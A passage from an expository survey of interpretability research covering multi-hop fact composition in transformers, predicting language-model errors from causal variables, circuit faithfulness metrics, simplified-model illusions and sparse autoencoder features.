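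*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a block of four layers that the network can apply several times. The block failed completely on reserved facts when applied once, but succeeded after about 7,000 passes through the training data when applied twice, and after about 2,000 when applied four times. An ordinary eight-layer network found the bridge entity for reserved facts but never the answer, so extra depth was not the reason for the improvement. In a separate experiment on longer chains of facts, applying the block more often at test time let the network follow chains longer than any in its training data, although too many repetitions made its answers worse.

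Zhang and colleagues tested shared weights in two network designs, on invented facts and on natural-language facts from Wikidata, an online database. The table shows the share of two-step questions the networks answered correctly.

| Network and data | Neither fact reserved | First fact reserved | Second fact reserved | Both reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented facts | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
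| Llama-style, invented facts | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| GPT-style, Wikidata | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Llama-style, Wikidata | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The gains support the explanation, but sharing weights also affects how the network represents the bridge entity, in addition to supplying a second copy of each fact. Zhang and colleagues compared the activation for a bridge entity in the fifth layer with the activation that the first layer computes when the same entity is in the input. The cosine similarity between the two activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the one with shared weights. The second stage may therefore work because it receives Michelle in a form that the early layers can already use.

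Zhang and Chen (2026) separated these two effects in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. A network with weight sharing alone correctly answered at most 1.2% of their out-of-distribution questions. Their test was harder than the original because it used only two or four two-step examples per fact, and none of the entities in the test questions had appeared in any two-step training example. In Wang and colleagues' world, an entity with one reserved fact had on average 19 other facts available for training examples.

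Zhang and Chen then built networks that convert the bridge entity back into the form of an input word before the second pass. The best of these reached 98% to 100% accuracy when trained to predict only the answers. When Zhang and Chen left out the conversion in one of the networks and passed on the raw activation, accuracy never exceeded 3%, although the network had identified the right bridge entity for at least 99.9% of the questions. So even when the second stage can reach the stored fact, it also needs to receive the entity in a form it can use.

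In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a related limit. They taught 2,000 new facts to a network with shared weights that had already grokked. The network could use a new fact as the first step almost at once, but when the new fact was the second step, it found the bridge entity and not the answer. This suggests that sharing weights does not make every stored fact available to both stages.

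He and colleagues also question how much grokking reveals about a network's mechanism. When they added training examples that used each reserved fact in both positions, the network developed the two-stage circuit within 300,000 steps instead of about a million. When they added examples only for the second position, accuracy still rose late, as in grokking, but they did not find the bridge entity in the middle layers with the logit lens. They call this "fake" grokking. The network may have represented the entity in a form the lens cannot detect, but it also failed to combine new facts with old ones, which supports their view that it had learned a different mechanism.

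### Changing the data instead

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the transformer's design, which prevents layers from sharing what they store. Venuto and Venuto (2026) dispute this in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, because they removed the failure from an ordinary eight-layer transformer by changing only its training data. They presented each individual fact a second time with a placeholder token, which put the fact's relation where the second relation appears in a two-step question. Although they added no two-step examples with reserved facts, the network learned to answer two-step questions about them, with complete accuracy in a world of 200 entities.

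In their control experiments, the network generalised to the reserved facts only when the unreserved facts also appeared in the new format, so the position alone was not responsible. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the unreserved facts link the format to the two-step rule, so that the network can process the reserved facts in the same way. This is a hypothesis about the network's internals, and the accuracy results alone don't show which layers store the reformatted facts.

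The two positions can be reconciled. An ordinary transformer can compose a fact if its training data lead it to store a second copy of that fact in a form the second stage can use. Without such data, the design does not supply that copy. Venuto and Venuto could reformat every fact because they had generated all of them, which would be much harder with ordinary text. When they reformatted only some of the reserved facts, the network generalised only partially in the small world and not at all in the full-sized one.

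### From small networks to language models

Most of these experiments train a network to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen trained one of their modified networks both ways. When trained on every token, the network reached an average peak accuracy of 78% on the out-of-distribution questions, but this fell to 49% by the end of training. It could still recall all the single facts and identify most of the bridge entities, so the decline was in the second step. A design that can generalise may therefore stop doing so when trained as language models are.

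Experiments on pretrained models provide some support for the account. Venuto and Venuto describe 2024 work by Biran and colleagues, who copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones so that the model could process them again. This corrected the models' answers to up to 66% of the two-step questions they had failed. Copying the activations back would help if the early layers held a fact that the later ones lacked. It would also help if the models found the bridge entity too late, leaving too few layers for the second lookup, an explanation that *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) attributes to earlier circuit studies.

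The same paper mentions that in some models, the answer becomes readable in an earlier layer than the bridge entity does, which fits the two-stage account less well. A network that always looked up Michelle first should not show this pattern, unless it represented her in a form the readout missed.

A model can avoid the problem by writing out its intermediate steps, as many current models do. Once it has written "Michelle", the word enters the first layer on the next pass, and the early copy of the fact is enough. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites a similar finding from an analysis of storage capacity, that two-step reasoning in a single pass often requires a model to learn each fact twice, and that writing out the steps removes this need. The limit still matters when a model has to work something out before it writes the next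 word.

Developers could also add more two-step examples to the training data. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) does this for a dataset of real-world questions by adding facts inferred from those already in it. It reports that grokking also occurs outside artificial data. If Wang and colleagues are right, these examples should help a model reason with the facts they use as a second step, but not with facts that still appear only on their own.

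Missing copies of facts can't account for every failure on two-step questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, made three statements of the form "A was born in the same year as B", and asked for a birth year that could be found only by combining the two kinds of statement. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, even though the prompt contained all the facts and the models did not have to recall any from their weights.

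## Predicting a language model's errors from its causal variables

In the two-step experiments, researchers could check every answer against a world they had invented, but people who use a language model often have no correct answers to check against. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the variables that lead a model to correct answers on familiar prompts can also be used to predict its mistakes on altered ones. On most of the shifts they tried, these variables predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did. But the method requires some knowledge of the algorithm that solves the task, and in the clearest cases that knowledge is enough to work out the right answer directly.

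### A small causal model of a large network

Causal abstraction is the theory of when a simple causal model, such as a short algorithm, correctly describes a more detailed one, such as a network. Each variable of the simple model corresponds to some part of the network's activations. The description is correct if every intervention that sets a variable in the simple model leads to the same answer as the corresponding change in the network. The partial sum in the network that adds three numbers was one such variable.

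A standard test case is the indirect object identification task, which uses prompts such as "Anna and Mark were working at the school. Mark decided to give a book to". The correct continuation is "Anna", the name that occurs only once. The prompts follow a template that researchers can fill with any names, places and objects. Researchers had already traced a circuit for the task in an older model, GPT-2 small.

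Huang and colleagues use a simple causal model of the task with one intermediate variable, V, which records whether the answer is the first or second name. Here V is "first". Setting V to "second" makes the causal model output "Mark". A researcher who has found V in the network should therefore be able to make the network answer "Mark" by changing only the activations that hold V.

### Distributed alignment search

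A network may spread a variable over many activations that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search looks for it as a set of directions in the space of activations. Let r_base and r_src be the activations at the same place in the network on two different inputs, and let Q be a matrix whose rows are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The method replaces r_base with

r_inv = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_src.

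The product QᵀQ r is the part of r that lies along the chosen directions. The formula takes this part from the source input and keeps the rest from the base input.

Suppose one layer of the adding network holds [1, 3, 5] on the base input and [4, 5, 6] on the source. Let Q be the single direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which picks out the sum of the first two numbers. The formula gives [3.5, 5.5, 5]. The first two numbers add up to 9, as they do in the source, and the total is 14, as we would expect if the network stored a partial sum and the swap replaced it.

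The search finds Q by training on many pairs of inputs. For each pair, the simple causal model supplies the answer y_cf that should follow the swap, and training adjusts Q to minimise

ℓ_Q = E[ −log P(y_cf | base input, with r_inv in place of r_base) ].

The network's weights stay fixed, and interchange intervention accuracy measures how well the resulting Q works. Huang and colleagues trained Q on 10,000 pairs, using only prompts that the network had answered correctly. Their main network was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. For the names task, they intervened in layers 9 to 12 at the second occurrence of the repeated name.

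### Counterfactual simulation

Once researchers have located V, they can check whether the model's answer to a new prompt depends on V in the usual way. Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation. It uses verified prompts, which are familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.

1. Run the model on the new prompt, and record its answer and the part of its activations that holds V.
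2. Draw k verified prompts at random.
3. Run the model on each of them with the recorded value of V inserted.
4. Use the simple causal model to work out what each answer should now be, given the value of V that the answer to the new prompt implies.
5. Take as the score the share of the k prompts on which the model gives the expected answer.

In one of their tasks, the language model must decide whether an item's price falls between two bounds. The simple causal model has two intermediate variables, one for whether the price is above the lower bound and one for whether it is below the upper bound. The answer is yes if both are true.

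Suppose a new prompt uses pounds instead of the usual dollars and asks whether a price of £6 is between £4 and £9. The model answers yes, which implies that the lower check passed, meaning the price was above the lower bound. The researcher takes ten verified dollar prompts in which the price is too low, such as $3 with bounds of $5 and $8, and inserts the lower check from the £6 prompt into each. If the model used its usual algorithm on the £6 prompt, all ten answers should change from no to yes. Say nine do, for a score of 0.9. On another prompt in pounds the model also answers yes, but inserting its lower check changes only four of the ten answers, for a score of 0.4. The second yes is more likely to be wrong, because something other than the lower check seems to have produced it. The researcher can test the upper check in the same way, using verified prompts in which the price is too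 high.

Using several verified prompts averages over everything in the activations except V. If B stands for this background, the score estimates

P(Y | V) = E_B[ P(Y | V, B) ].

Another version of the method bases the score on the probability of the first few tokens of the expected answer. This is useful when no simple rule can extract a yes or a no from the model's text.

The procedure tests whether an answer came from the variable, but the variable may have the wrong value. Suppose the model misreads £6 as £60, so the upper check fails and the model answers no. Inserting this failed check into ten verified prompts would change all ten answers to no, and the wrong answer would get a perfect score. For the names task, Huang and colleagues also allow the tester to infer V's value from the new prompt instead of from the model's answer. This would expose such an error, but a tester who can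 infer the value already knows the correct answer.

### Value probing

Value probing is cheaper because it needs no extra runs of the model. Researchers train a linear classifier τ on verified prompts to read the value of V from the activations x that hold it. For a new prompt, the score is the classifier's highest probability for any value:

score = max_i τ(x)_i.

If the classifier gives "check passed" a probability of 0.97 on one prompt and 0.58 on another, the answer to the second is more likely to be wrong. The classifier can be trained on right answers alone, unlike an ordinary probe for correctness, which must also be trained on wrong ones.

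Huang and colleagues expected low scores for activations between two values of V, or outside the region containing all the familiar values. The second expectation is doubtful because a linear classifier usually becomes more confident as an activation moves away from the boundary between two values. A shift that pushes activations far to one side could therefore produce high scores for inputs unlike any the classifier was trained on. In their tests, value probing generally did worse than counterfactual simulation.

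### Ten shifts that lowered accuracy

Besides the names and prices, the experiments covered three tasks whose mechanisms researchers only partly understand. In the first, the model names the country a city is in. The second, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In the third, the model is told to pretend it knows nothing about the Harry Potter books and then asked which book a passage comes from. Its answer counts as correct if it doesn't reveal the source.

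Llama's developers have not released its training data, so Huang and colleagues count a prompt as out-of-distribution if it changes details that the task's solution should not depend on, such as the currency. For exam questions, they replaced the option letters with words. In an example on a poster about the work, the model answers an algebra question correctly when the options are labelled A to D, but incorrectly when they are labelled Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta.

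They chose two shifts for each task, ten in all, because these lowered the model's accuracy. Accuracy on the names task fell from 98% to 83% when the names were those of Chinese poets, written in Chinese, and to 71% when the question was rephrased. For longer Harry Potter passages, accuracy fell only from 97% to 96%. Because the shifts were chosen for their difficulty, the results don't show how the methods compare on changes that the model handles easily.

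Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The measure was AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The main baselines were the model's confidence, calculated in four ways from its output probabilities, and a probe trained to predict wrong answers from the activations at the end of the prompt.

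| Shift | Counterfactual simulation | Best of four confidence scores | Probe at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Names in Chinese | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| City prompts with labels in another language | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| City prompts with examples only from Suriname | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Exam questions with a misleading extra option | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
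| Harry Potter question rephrased | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation scored best on eight of the ten shifts, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. But on longer Harry Potter passages, confidence in the answer tokens scored 0.931, while one version of counterfactual simulation scored 0.860.

The methods were much closer on familiar prompts. The probe scored 0.955 on ordinary price questions and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, but the probe dropped to 0.627 after the change of currency. It had presumably learned signs of error specific to the original prompts, much as a classifier can learn a spurious feature.

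The city task gives the clearest evidence about the size of the shift. The prompt lists two cities with their countries and then asks for the country of a third. When both examples came from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and the best confidence score reached 0.933. When both came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation scored about 0.93 in both cases. This is probably because the model sometimes repeats the country from the examples. It can do this with high confidence, but the activations for the third city do not hold that country, so inserting them into another prompt does not reproduce the answer.

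Balanced test sets make the scores easy to compare, but they make the methods look more useful as alarms than they would be in practice. The model was still right 91% of the time after the change of currency, so it would make about 90 errors on 1,000 prompts. Suppose an alarm catches three-quarters of the errors and wrongly flags a quarter of the correct answers, which is roughly what a score of 0.856 allows. It would flag about 68 errors and 228 correct answers, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would mark actual errors.

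### Which causal variables are useful

Much of counterfactual simulation's gain over earlier methods seems to come from inserting the causal variables into other prompts, and the rest from knowing which activations hold them. When Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary correctness probe on those activations, it scored 0.693 after the change of currency and 0.806 on the Chinese names. Both scores are better than those of the probe at the end of the prompt, but well below the 0.856 and 0.997 of counterfactual simulation.

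A strong causal effect doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Across the layers and subspace sizes tested, predictions on familiar prompts generally improved as interchange intervention accuracy rose, until that accuracy was close to 1. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A plausible example is an early activation that holds the item's price. Replacing it changes the answer as expected, but the model may represent the price correctly and then make a mistake in the comparison. Predicting such an error requires a variable from after the comparison.

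The exam questions show the opposite problem, a variable that comes too late in the computation. The questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share only the multiple-choice format, so the simple causal model contains only a variable for the position of the chosen option. If the language model makes an algebra mistake and then clearly chooses the second option, inserting its position variable into another question will make it choose the second option there too. The swap works perfectly, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. On familiar exam questions, confidence predicted errors slightly better than counterfactual simulation did (0.810 to 0.785).

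### What the method requires

Each score takes k extra runs of the model. In the price task, the answers used for scoring were 98 tokens long, so assessing one answer with ten verified prompts would mean generating 980 extra tokens. Huang and colleagues did not run the method on a 70-billion-parameter model because it would have taken too much computation. They did try it on two other models with familiar city prompts. The method scored slightly higher than confidence on the base version of the 8-billion-parameter model (0.892 against 0.867) and much higher on an older 13-billion-parameter model (0.877 against 0.649).

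Counterfactual simulation does not use wrong answers for training. But the researchers chose the layers with the highest AUC-ROC on familiar prompts, which requires some known errors to calculate. A user would therefore need labels for a set of ordinary prompts to set up the method, but not for the shifted ones.

The greater restriction is that someone has to propose the simple causal model. In the tasks about names and prices, the algorithm is fully known, and a short program could answer the questions without a language model. These tasks test the principle well, but nobody needs to predict a language model's errors on them. Huang and colleagues answer that partial knowledge of the algorithm is often enough, and that many practical tasks have a shared structure the method could use. One of their examples, which they did not test, is a medical report in which the model inserts references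 to a patient's records, so that the text follows a template.

### Maps that can find any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) raises a more basic objection, about the search for the variables. It argues that researchers can find almost any algorithm in almost any network if they are allowed to use any non-linear map between activations and variables.

This can happen in a simplified price task, where the network only has to decide whether a price is above a lower bound. Suppose an early layer holds just the two numbers, a bound of 5 and a price of 8. A non-linear map can rewrite these as "above", a gap of 3 and a bound of 5. If a researcher replaces "above" with "below" and converts back, the bound is still 5, but the price is now 2. The rest of the network compares the two numbers and answers no, just as it would if the intervention had changed a stored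 result of the comparison. The researcher might conclude that the network had already compared the numbers in the early layer, although the map made that comparison.

A flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. If every input produces different activations, and the later layers can produce each possible answer from some set of activations, the map can match every combination of the hypothesised variables to activations that give the desired answer. Interchange intervention accuracy would then be perfect even for a hypothesis that has nothing to do with how the network works.

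One reply is to restrict the map, as distributed alignment search does by allowing only linear subspaces. A linear map can't turn two prices into "above" or "below", and it can't store an arbitrary table. But activations are not entirely linear, so the search may miss a variable that the network uses. The restriction also doesn't remove the problem completely. In the earlier adding network, the layer held three separate numbers and had not added any of them. Projecting onto the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 added the first two, yet the swap gave the answer expected of a stored partial sum.

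Another reply is to test the map on inputs that weren't used to fit it. There is no reason to expect a lookup table fitted to dollar prices to work for pounds. Huang and colleagues fitted their maps only to familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly, so their results on shifted prompts are valuable evidence. A map that merely matched the familiar prompts would be unlikely to distinguish right from wrong answers after a shift. The results therefore support the claim that the subspaces hold information the model uses, but they don't establish that the simple causal model is the only one that fits.

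### Scores based on a whole circuit

Even when nobody knows the algorithm a network uses, a researcher can check whether the network is using the same connections as before. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to vision transformers, which classify images. It gives each connection a weight that estimates how much ablating that connection would change the output. The full set of weights is the paper's version of a circuit, and calculating it requires images but no labels.

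Peng and colleagues derive two measures from these circuits. Dependency Depth Bias is used to choose among several networks before deployment, and compares how much each network depends on its deeper layers with how much it depends on its shallower ones. The Circuit Shift Score is used to monitor one network after deployment, and measures the distance between its circuits on familiar and new images. One version of the score ranks the connections in each circuit by weight and compares the rankings. They report that the two measures correlated more strongly with performance after a shift than existing label-free measures did, by an average of 13.4% and 34.1% respectively.

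The supplement to *Inside-Out* gives detailed results for PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers trained networks on one style and tested them on each of the others, which makes 12 combinations. On average, accuracy on the training style accounted for 77% of the variation in accuracy on the new style, and the version of the depth measure based on connections to the output accounted for 86%. The depth measure did better in every combination except training on paintings and testing on photographs, where it accounted for 96% of the variation and accuracy on the training style accounted for 98%.

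These figures come from a very mixed collection of networks. Those trained from random weights averaged 48% accuracy on the training style and 20% on new ones, while those pretrained on ImageNet photographs averaged 97% and 68%. A measure can get a high correlation in such a collection by separating badly trained networks from well-trained ones. The 270 bracket classifiers of Li and colleagues were a harder test in this respect, because they all had almost the same accuracy on familiar strings.

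In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) develops a similar idea for language models. He measures how consistently a model uses one circuit across different inputs, and reports from three case studies that this consistency predicts some aspects of how the model generalises.

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) scores a model from its weights alone, without any data from the new setting. The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class of input minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. It could help a developer choose among models, but a model's score is the same for every shift, so it can't show which shift will cause trouble.

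Predicting errors from a circuit can also require knowing the right answers in advance. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses extra training to concentrate a language model's behaviour in fewer connections, then predicts the original model's errors from how strongly the smaller circuit favours the right answer over the alternatives. The median AUC-ROC was 0.894, compared with 0.645 for a circuit of the same size without the extra training. The original model's own preference between the answers would score 1, because it defines what counts as an error. The result therefore measures how closely the circuit imitates the model, and the method cannot find errors without an answer key.

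### A competition on olympiad problems

A public competition now tests whether any of these approaches work on harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a task that uses questions from mathematical olympiads and leading models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will also solve the changed versions.

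To create these versions, mathematicians write a short program for each problem that computes the answer from its inputs. For a geometry question about a triangle, the inputs are the three side lengths, so the organisers can generate any number of new triangles with known answers. The proposal first describes a model as robust if it solves all the versions, but its formal definition counts a model as non-robust only if it fails on most of them. The organisers plan to leave out unclear cases.

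The competition's task is harder than that of Huang and colleagues, whose methods examine the model's activations on the altered prompt after it has answered. Entrants have to judge from a correct answer to the original problem whether the model's method will still work on the altered one. They also have no agreed algorithm to look for, since olympiad problems may have little in common.

The private test set will pair at least eight models with 30 unpublished problems, for about 240 cases. In a trial with one model of 8 billion parameters, a probe on the last token of the input predicted robustness with 58% accuracy, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. With margins of 7.5 and 10 percentage points, the probe's result is hardly distinguishable from chance.

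The rules allow entrants to use output probabilities and other statistics that don't depend on the model's internals, so a refined measure of confidence could win. Štefánik and colleagues plan to publish the final rankings in December 2026, with separate results for each model and each type of change.

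## Explanations tested outside the data they were found on

Huang and colleagues located causal variables on familiar prompts and then used them to judge a model's answers to altered ones. Researchers have tested few circuits in a comparable way. As Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers typically find a circuit using one prompt format and then analyse it only in that format. The resulting explanation may fail on other prompts, even when the network handles them well.

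### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model, a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that fall into seven classes. In the earlier example, where Anna and Mark are at the school and Mark decides to give away a book, this circuit supplies "Anna".

At the second "Mark", duplicate-token heads attend to the earlier "Mark" and signal that the name is a repeat. Induction heads provide a similar signal by attending to the word after the earlier "Mark", using input from previous-token heads. At the end of the prompt, inhibition heads use these signals to turn the name-mover heads' attention away from "Mark", and the name-mover heads copy "Anna" to the output. Researchers summarise this as a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that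 remains.

The usual measure of success is the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, log P(Anna) − log P(Mark). To test the circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and divide the logit difference that remains by that of the full network. This ratio is the circuit's faithfulness. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone produces the same logit difference as the full network.

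### When both names repeat

If the prompt also includes the sentence "Anna was tired" before Mark gives the book away, both names occur twice, so an algorithm that discards repeated names has nothing left to output. If "Anna" occurs three times, an algorithm that discards the most repeated name would output "Mark". Nainani and colleagues tested the full network and the isolated circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. They then looked for a better circuit for the new prompts by restoring some connections that the original circuit left out.

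| Times the right name occurs | Full network | Original circuit | Faithfulness of original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | none added |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 |

A logit difference of 3.48 corresponds to giving "Anna" about 33 times the probability of "Mark", and 1.23 to about 3.4 times. The full network therefore still favoured the right name on the new prompts, but less strongly. The isolated circuit did almost as well as before, or slightly better, on prompts that its supposed algorithm cannot solve.

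Nainani and colleagues traced this success to the ablation. Only "Mark" repeats in the original prompts, so the second "Mark" is the only repeated name that the circuit connects to the duplicate-token heads. Isolating the circuit cuts off the signal from the second "Anna", so the inhibition heads receive a signal from only one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer. In the full network, one of these heads attends about equally to the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it attends to "Mark" more than twice as much as to "Anna".

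The circuits for the new prompts use the same 26 heads. Nainani and colleagues repeated the original search for influential heads on the new prompts and found the same ones. They had to add 10 connections to the original 110 when "Anna" occurred twice, and 20 when it occurred three times. The enlarged circuits account for a little under four-fifths of the full network's logit difference.

It is only partly clear how the network chooses between two repeated names. Two inhibition heads attend mainly to "Mark" even in the full network, which helps explain why the network usually answers correctly. The network also does better when "Anna" comes first in the prompt, and one previous-token head attends mostly to whichever name comes first.

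Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This fairly describes its parts, since the same heads do similar work on all three kinds of prompt. The three-step algorithm generalises much less well, because it gives the wrong answer or none on prompts that the network usually gets right. The isolated circuit's high scores are not evidence of generalisation, because the ablation removed what made the new prompts difficult.

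### How the ablation affects the score

The score can also change when the prompts stay the same. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices researchers make when testing a circuit, including what to ablate, at which words, and what to put in its place. It compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made all the same choices.

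Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the full network's logit difference. They ablated whole heads, replacing each output with its average over prompts containing three different names, so that no name repeated. But they described their circuit as a set of connections between heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the word positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. This is worrying because this test best matches the original hypothesis. Replacing activations with those from a single other prompt, rather than with averages, gave lower scores, and so did ablating at every word position rather than only the specified ones. Across all combinations of these choices, some scores were above 100% and others were below zero.

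A circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.5 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 98%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives 294%, because the small denominator on the second prompt produces a percentage of 500%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation. Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores, with a few prompts in the tens of thousands of per cent.

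Scores for individual prompts also varied widely under a single method, so a circuit can match the network on average but not on many of the prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, reports that GPT-2 small answers 79.7% of its prompts correctly. A circuit that reproduces the network's average preference may not explain or predict the network's errors on the other fifth.

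Miller and colleagues also examined tiny transformers whose weights come directly from a short program, so the true algorithm is known. One calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A connection from its input to an attention head carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection therefore seems unnecessary when its activation is replaced with one from another input, which changes nothing, but essential when the activation is replaced with zero, which destroys the position information. When the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, three automatic search methods recovered it perfectly.

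The choice of ablation therefore partly determines what a circuit explains. Replacing activations with their average over prompts with three different names removes information about which name repeats but preserves what those prompts share, such as the information that a name comes next. The indirect-object circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, but not how it determines that the next word should be a name. Miller and colleagues suggest replacing activations with zeros to include that step.

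### Simplified copies that part from the original

Once researchers know which heads matter, they often simplify the activations to see what the heads respond to. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, by Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), tests whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on inputs from a different distribution.

Two-layer transformers were trained on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening ones. Their accuracy was perfect on familiar patterns of opening and closing, almost perfect on new patterns, and about 75% on strings with deeper nesting.

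An attention head decides how much weight to give an earlier token by comparing two lists of numbers, a query for the current token and a key for the earlier one. Friedman and colleagues recorded these lists on 1,000 training strings, found the directions in which they varied most, and discarded the rest. With only four directions left in the second layer, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have predicted failures that the original did not have.

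A likely reason is that the training strings determined which directions to keep. Dropping a direction that hardly varies on those strings does little harm there, but that direction may carry information the network needs for an unusual pattern.

Another simplification, which did not depend on the data, made the head give all its weight to the highest-scoring token. The simplified copy was faithful to the original on new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting, so it would have led a researcher to overestimate the real network's accuracy there.

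Friedman and colleagues also trained larger networks to predict the next character of Java functions. They found similar gaps when they tested these networks on code with deeper nesting and on other programming languages. The gaps were larger for some kinds of prediction than others. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplified copy is most likely to fail when the network must use one feature in a precise way, and less likely to fail when several nearby clues support the same prediction.

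These experiments and those on the indirect-object circuit used networks much smaller than today's leading models. They show that an explanation can match a network on familiar inputs and fail on unfamiliar ones, but not how often this happens in larger models.

### Sparse autoencoder features on new data

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to avoid part of this problem. An ordinary probe can use any direction in the activations, including one that separates the training examples by chance. If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them might be less likely to learn such a direction. But the SAE itself learns from a particular set of texts, and the probe cannot use information that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

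The reported results on shifted data are discouraging. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes on SAE features failed under distribution shift, and a post by Google DeepMind's safety researchers on negative results for SAEs in downstream tasks. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a refusal feature found using chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text. They add that SAEs have shown promise when data are scarce or corrupted, particularly if the spurious features are simple.

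The short descriptions that researchers give to features are another source of error. Researchers often check a description by testing whether it predicts when the feature will be active on new text. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that descriptions can score well on this test even when the structure they describe is random. A good score therefore doesn't establish that training produced the feature or that the network uses it.

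### Saying what an experiment estimates

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers could anticipate many of these failures if they stated three things about each claim: the quantity they want to know (the estimand), the interventions they used to estimate it, and the set of alternative explanations their evidence cannot exclude (the equivalence class). An explanation is identifiable up to that class if the evidence rules out everything else.

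For the indirect-object circuit, the estimand was the share of the average logit difference that survives an ablation in which activations are replaced with averages from prompts with three names. This test could not rule out any algorithm that behaves the same way when only one name repeats, such as discarding all repeated names or discarding the name that is the subject of the last sentence. A prompt in which both names repeat can distinguish these two algorithms, unlike the original prompts.

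Joshi and colleagues describe the quantity using Pearl's causal ladder, which has a rung for each of three kinds of question. The table applies the ladder to their refusal example, where h is the model's activations at some layer and y is its response.

| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it leaves unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association: p(y given h) | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
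| Intervention: p(y given do(h = h′)) | Does overwriting them change how often the model refuses? | The edit changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the edit will work against new attacks |
| Counterfactual: y with h set to h′, for one observed prompt | On a prompt where the model complied, would this edit have made it refuse? | The edit would have caused refusal in that run | The edit would work on other prompts |

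Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder is not enough to answer questions on a higher one. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 harmful requests, and overwriting some activations raises this to 60. The edit may have turned 40 compliant answers into refusals and left the other answers unchanged. Or it may have turned 60 compliant answers into refusals while making the model comply with all 20 requests it used to refuse. Both edits have the same effect on the refusal rate, but the second would be a much worse safeguard.

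A researcher can rerun a network on the same input, so it would be easy to check here which of the 100 answers change. Joshi and colleagues argue that most interpretability experiments still don't establish counterfactuals, the top rung of the causal ladder, because they lack a model of which factors to hold fixed. This objection is strongest when the question is about a concept rather than a specified activation. For example, whether the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful depends on which activations count as that representation, and different choices could give different answers.

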